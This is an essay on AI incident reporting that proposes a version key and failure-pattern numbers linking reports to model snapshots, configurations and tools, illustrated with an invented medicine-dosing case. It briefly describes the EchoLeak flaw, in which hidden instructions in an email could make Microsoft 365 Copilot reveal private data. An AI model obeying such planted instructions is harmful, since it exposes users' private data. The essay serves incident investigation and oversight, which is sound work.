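Ezell and colleagues recommend that every incident report about an AI agent give the exact version of the model and of the system around it. They also recommend including non-sensitive settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. With this information, investigators could group incidents that involve the same system and try to reconstruct what happened. The report should also give the version of each tool. If an agent books the wrong flight, the booking tool may have changed since last week even if the model has not.

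A version number is of little use unless someone recorded what changed in that version. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to log changes to the training data, human feedback and training methods, and to the code that connects the model to its tools. Their example is EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that had a CVE number but no version for customers to look up. According to public notices, hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal private data. To judge whether Microsoft had fixed the cause, investigators would need the change logs for Copilot's defences and for the later patch.

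Sidhu and colleagues propose that companies save the model version and configuration alongside the inputs and outputs. A second, time-stamped log would record model updates, new safety filters and changes to the tools the model can use. Companies would store these records in a form that reveals tampering.

The reporting template from Sidhu and colleagues makes the model's name and version compulsory. It lets people mark the incident's dates as known, estimated or unknown, but offers no such options for the version. Someone reporting a dangerous answer from ChatGPT would have to guess, because OpenAI does not disclose which snapshot serves the app. Adding an "unknown" box would fit their principles, which include asking first for what people can reasonably provide. Rejecting incomplete reports could lose a lot of evidence. In a study they cite of generative AI cloud services, people rather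 than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

Providers also need to know which changes to disclose. Laws often refer to a "substantial" or "material" change without defining it clearly. Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing these terms with three triggers.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in test scores or in refusals of unsafe requests, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the system again in full |
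| Drift | A measurable shift in the answers to a large set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer (which splits text into units for the model) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time |

The component trigger is the most useful for a version key because a provider can apply it without determining whether behaviour has changed. Each disclosure could include a revision number for investigators to look up. OpenAI's October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model might have met the capability trigger too, since it greatly reduced undesirable responses.

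But the list of components leaves out the software that runs the model, where Anthropic's 2025 compiler error occurred. Only the drift trigger could have caught that error, which Anthropic's own evaluations had missed. Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations. They also warn that a provider could keep the answers to the test prompts steady while other answers changed, and suggest rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones.

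### A version key in five steps

None of these proposals is a complete method for following one failure from version to version, so the design below combines their records with a key that several organisations fill in together and a permanent number for each kind of failure.

1. The person reporting gives the product's name, the time of the incident and the conversation or request identifier, if there is one.
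2. The companies involved use their logs to find the snapshot behind each message, the host and the *configuration revision*, a number that stands for the exact combination of prompt, filters, tools and settings at that moment.
3. The receiving body, such as a regulator or a public register, stores the completed key together with the version's lineage and exposure.
4. The receiving body checks whether the failure matches a known pattern and attaches that pattern's number, or opens a new one.
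5. Someone tests later versions for the pattern, and the receiving body publishes the results.

Ezell and colleagues note that people who report a problem to OpenAI can already include the conversation's identifier, which lets the company find the logs. An app could fill in the product, time and identifier automatically when someone presses a report button.

The second step often needs information from more than one company. When an app runs on another developer's model, the app's maker knows the prompt and tools, the model's developer knows which snapshot was used, and a separate hosting company may be the only one that knows the numerical precision. Each company could mark its part of the key as known, estimated or unknown.

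A version's lineage and exposure are easier to collect before an incident. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a talk at a US National Institute of Standards and Technology workshop, Turri (2026) proposed documenting AI systems in advance and linking government registries of these systems to incident reports. A provider could enter a version's lineage in such a registry at release, then record its exposure each month as the number of conversations.

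The pattern number in the fourth step identifies a way of failing that may appear in many events and versions, whereas an incident number identifies one event. The AI Incident Database's "variants" are a partial precedent. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant as an event that resembles an earlier incident in its causes, its harms and the system involved. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether repeated occurrences of a failure should count as one incident or many. A register that uses both kinds of number can report both counts.

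Software could help find matches. Russo and colleagues used language software to rank the database's existing incidents by how similar they were in meaning to a new report. Including each report's full description as well as its title improved the ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points. The software was matching news reports to the events described in them, which is easier than recognising the same fault in two different events. It could miss complaints that share a cause but sound unrelated, as they did during Anthropic's serving faults, or wrongly match similar complaints that have different causes. A person would still have to approve each match.

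Each pattern is marked *reproduced*, *not reproduced* or *untested* for each model version. A new version starts as untested, even if its predecessor passed. The entry gives the number of trials and failures, because "not reproduced" after ten attempts is much weaker evidence than after a thousand.

### An invented report and two successor models

In an invented case, a patient photographs a medicine leaflet in a health app on 3 March and asks how much to take. The app answers 50 milligrams instead of 5. Her pharmacist notices the mistake before she takes any, and she presses the app's report button.

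The button sends the app's name, the time and a request identifier. The app's maker finds that the app was running configuration revision 41, which included version 2.3 of a program that turns photographed leaflets into text. The model's provider finds that the alias in the request pointed to its February snapshot. The receiving body files the report as incident 1207. It finds no similar pattern, so it opens pattern 88, for answers that take a dose from the wrong column of a table.

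The receiving body then tests revision 41 on 200 different leaflets. The app gives the wrong dose for 12 of them, or 6%.

In May, the provider replaces the February snapshot, and in the same week the app's maker installs version 3.0 of the leaflet reader. The new combination makes no mistakes on the 200 leaflets. If the error rate were still 6%, the chance of making no mistakes would be 0.94²⁰⁰, or about four in a million, so the app has almost certainly improved. With only 20 leaflets, the chance would have been 29%. By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

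Replacing the model made little difference. When the receiving body runs the May snapshot with the old leaflet reader, the app gets 11 of the 200 doses wrong. The old reader had been running the columns of some tables together. Other apps that still use version 2.3 of the reader have a reason to update it, even if they run a different model.

The provider releases a second successor in September. With the new leaflet reader, it gets 9 of the 200 doses wrong. The logs show that this model often ignores the reader's text and tries to read the photograph itself. Patients would get the same kind of wrong answer as before, but repairing the reader would not prevent it. The receiving body therefore narrows pattern 88 to the reader's fault, opens pattern 93 for the new fault, and links the two.

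| Snapshot | Leaflet reader | Wrong doses | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 2.3 | 12 of 200 | Pattern 88 reproduced |
| May | 3.0 | 0 of 200 | Pattern 88 not reproduced |
| May | 2.3 | 11 of 200 | Pattern 88 reproduced |
| September | 3.0 | 9 of 200 | Pattern 93 reproduced |
| September | 2.3 | No test | Pattern 88 untested |

If the record had contained only model names, it would have shown a fault in the February model that disappeared in May and returned in September. A developer might then have spent months looking for a change in training to explain the pattern.

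### How detailed the key should be

A detailed key can leave too few reports in each group to be useful. In another invented example, investigators have 12 reports about a product that ran on two snapshots, three hosts and ten configuration revisions. That makes 60 possible combinations, or an average of 0.2 reports per combination. Grouping by product name alone would put all 12 reports together, but they might describe several unrelated faults.

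The register can store the most detailed key it can get, so that it doesn't have to choose between keying reports by snapshot, by host or by component. Investigators can then group the same reports in any of these ways, whereas they may be unable to recover details later if nobody recorded them.

Suppose that 11 of the 12 reports involve one search tool, which the product used in 30% of its conversations. If the tool had nothing to do with the failure, each report would have a 30% chance of involving it, and the chance of 11 or more would be

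12 × 0.3¹¹ × 0.7 + 0.3¹² ≈ 0.000015,

or about 1 in 65,000. Investigators who check many components are more likely to find a coincidence, so they should multiply this figure by the number they checked. For 20 components, the result is about 1 in 3,200, which is still strong evidence against the tool. The calculation assumes that the reports are independent and that people are equally likely to report a failure whichever tool was involved. It also depends on exposure. If the product had used the search tool in 95% of its conversations, 11 reports out of 12 would be unremarkable.

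Investigators can use lineage to make a similar comparison when they suspect a part inside the model. Developers often train one base model and then adjust it in different ways to make several snapshots. If a failure appears in two snapshots with the same base but not in a third with a different base, the base is a reasonable place to start looking. Investigators could also count reports about an older snapshot, at reduced weight, when estimating the failure rate of a newer one with the same base.

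Pattern numbers can be too broad or too narrow. A single number for "false legal citations" would cover both invented cases and real cases cited for something they do not support. If models invented fewer cases but miscited more real ones, the total might hardly change. A separate number for every invented case would make it hard to see that they are all the same failure. A useful rule is to give two events the same number if the same test can detect both and the same repair would probably fix both. Investigators often will not know the repair at first, so they need to be able to split or merge patterns later without deleting the old numbers.

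### Checking the provider's answer

Much of the information that ties a report to a model version would come from the provider, which may be at fault. The provider could misread its logs or blame a snapshot it has already retired. No provider Abraham and Bucknall examined gives outsiders a way to confirm which system it served.

Content hashes could make it harder for a provider to change its record of a configuration later. On the day a configuration goes into service, the provider would publish a hash of its files. The hash would not reveal the prompt, and random text added before hashing would prevent anyone from discovering it by hashing likely guesses. An investigator who later obtained the files could hash them again to check whether the provider had altered them. As with Replicate's hashes, outsiders would still have to trust that the servers ran those files.

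Some APIs return a version identifier with each answer. An app's developer can save these identifiers as a second record, which the provider cannot edit. The provider still chooses the identifiers, but it could not name a different version after an incident without contradicting the developer's logs.

Outsiders can also put the same questions to a model every day and look for sudden changes. If the answers shift on a day when the provider logged no update, investigators have a reason to ask for an explanation. Many providers' terms of service could discourage this kind of testing. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider.

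They also suggest calculating what share of deployed versions have no entry in the provider's change log. A register that received version keys could do this easily, since any key without a matching entry would indicate a possible silent update.

### Protecting secrets and the people who report

Companies often keep their system prompts confidential, and attackers could use precise details of a safety filter to get around it. The public record could therefore give only the number of the configuration revision, while the receiving body would have the right to see the revision's contents. The numbers would still reveal how often a company changes its product and which revisions fail most. Tesla objected to releasing its crash data for a similar reason.

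A detailed key can also identify the person who reported the incident. An exact time, an unusual host and a rare configuration might together identify one hospital ward. A provider can use a conversation identifier to find someone's account, which could discourage an employee from reporting a problem with a system their employer built. The template by Sidhu and colleagues requires the reporter's first name and surname. Turri instead suggests a channel that removes names, so that engineers and whistleblowers can describe failures without fear of retaliation.

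A register that copied NASA's practice of destroying the original report would have to complete the version key first. It could then delete the identifier and publish only the month and the snapshot.

Providers could make the identifier unnecessary by showing a short version code next to each answer. Everyone using the same version would see the same code, so a person could copy it into a report without revealing who they were. The code would also help where no logs exist. As Ezell and colleagues point out, OpenAI and Anthropic offer some customers agreements under which they store no conversation data, so the company would have nothing to look up with an identifier. Codes would protect privacy less during small experiments, because the code for a version with only 50 users would show that the report came from one of those 50 people.

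### What companies would have to keep

A version key is useful only while the records it refers to still exist. Logs are usually the first to be deleted. According to Ezell and colleagues, as of 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. A patient who complained after three months might have a valid request identifier for logs that had already been deleted.

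Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when agents do riskier work, such as helping people make financial decisions. A cheaper option would be to store version records separately from conversations. A list matching request identifiers to version codes need not contain anything the user wrote, so a company could keep it for years after deleting the conversations. Old configurations are also cheap to store, since most consist of text and settings.

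Weights take up more space, and running an old model ties up expensive chips. Medical research gives some idea of how quickly access can end. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers published between 2022 and March 2026. In 41.6% of these mentions, the provider had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 57 appeared after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

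That percentage is now too low because the study treated GPT-4o as having no retirement date, and OpenAI has since announced that it will remove the model from its API in January 2027. GPT-4o accounts for 14.8% of the mentions. If all of them fell within the two-year limit, the total would be about 56%, so the correct figure is between the study's percentage and 56%.

The study measured loss of access, not whether anyone had tried and failed to repeat the research. It left out abstracts that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", because the team could not match those names to a model. Incident registers have the same problem. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend that journals require the exact version, that publishers add a field for the version and date of use, and that researchers who need lasting results choose open models and archive the weights.

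For closed models, preservation depends on the provider. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but this does not give outsiders access to them. Other companies' practices are harder to determine. Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard has six questions about retirement, such as notice periods and length of support, but none about whether the provider keeps the weights afterwards. Among the hosts they examined, Replicate came closest to what an investigator needs. It keeps earlier versions available under their content hashes, so someone who noted the hash at the time of an incident can run that version again.

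Providers could also let investigators use a retired model under supervision. Ezell and colleagues propose access on the company's premises or through a special interface, with technical help, for incidents serious enough to justify it. The provider would not have to return the model to public service.

With the weights, the configuration and the original inputs, an investigator could find out whether the old version still produces the failure under the same conditions, how often, and whether a different prompt would have prevented it. They could also test an old model for a failure that people discovered only in its successor, which is the only way to tell whether the failure is new.

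A preserved model may not reproduce the exact answer a user received, because models choose words partly at random. Only a log or the user's own copy can show what that answer was. The weights alone would not reproduce Anthropic's 2025 serving faults either. The same Claude models would probably answer normally on repaired software, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the complaints were mistaken. An agent's behaviour may also be hard to reproduce, because it can depend on a web page or inbox that has changed since the incident.

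An archive also cannot show how many people encountered the failure while the model was in use. In the invented case, an investigator could run the February snapshot on thousands of leaflets and measure its error rate precisely. But to estimate how many patients received a wrong dose, the investigator would also need to know how many had asked about a leaflet, and the app's maker would have had to count them at the time.
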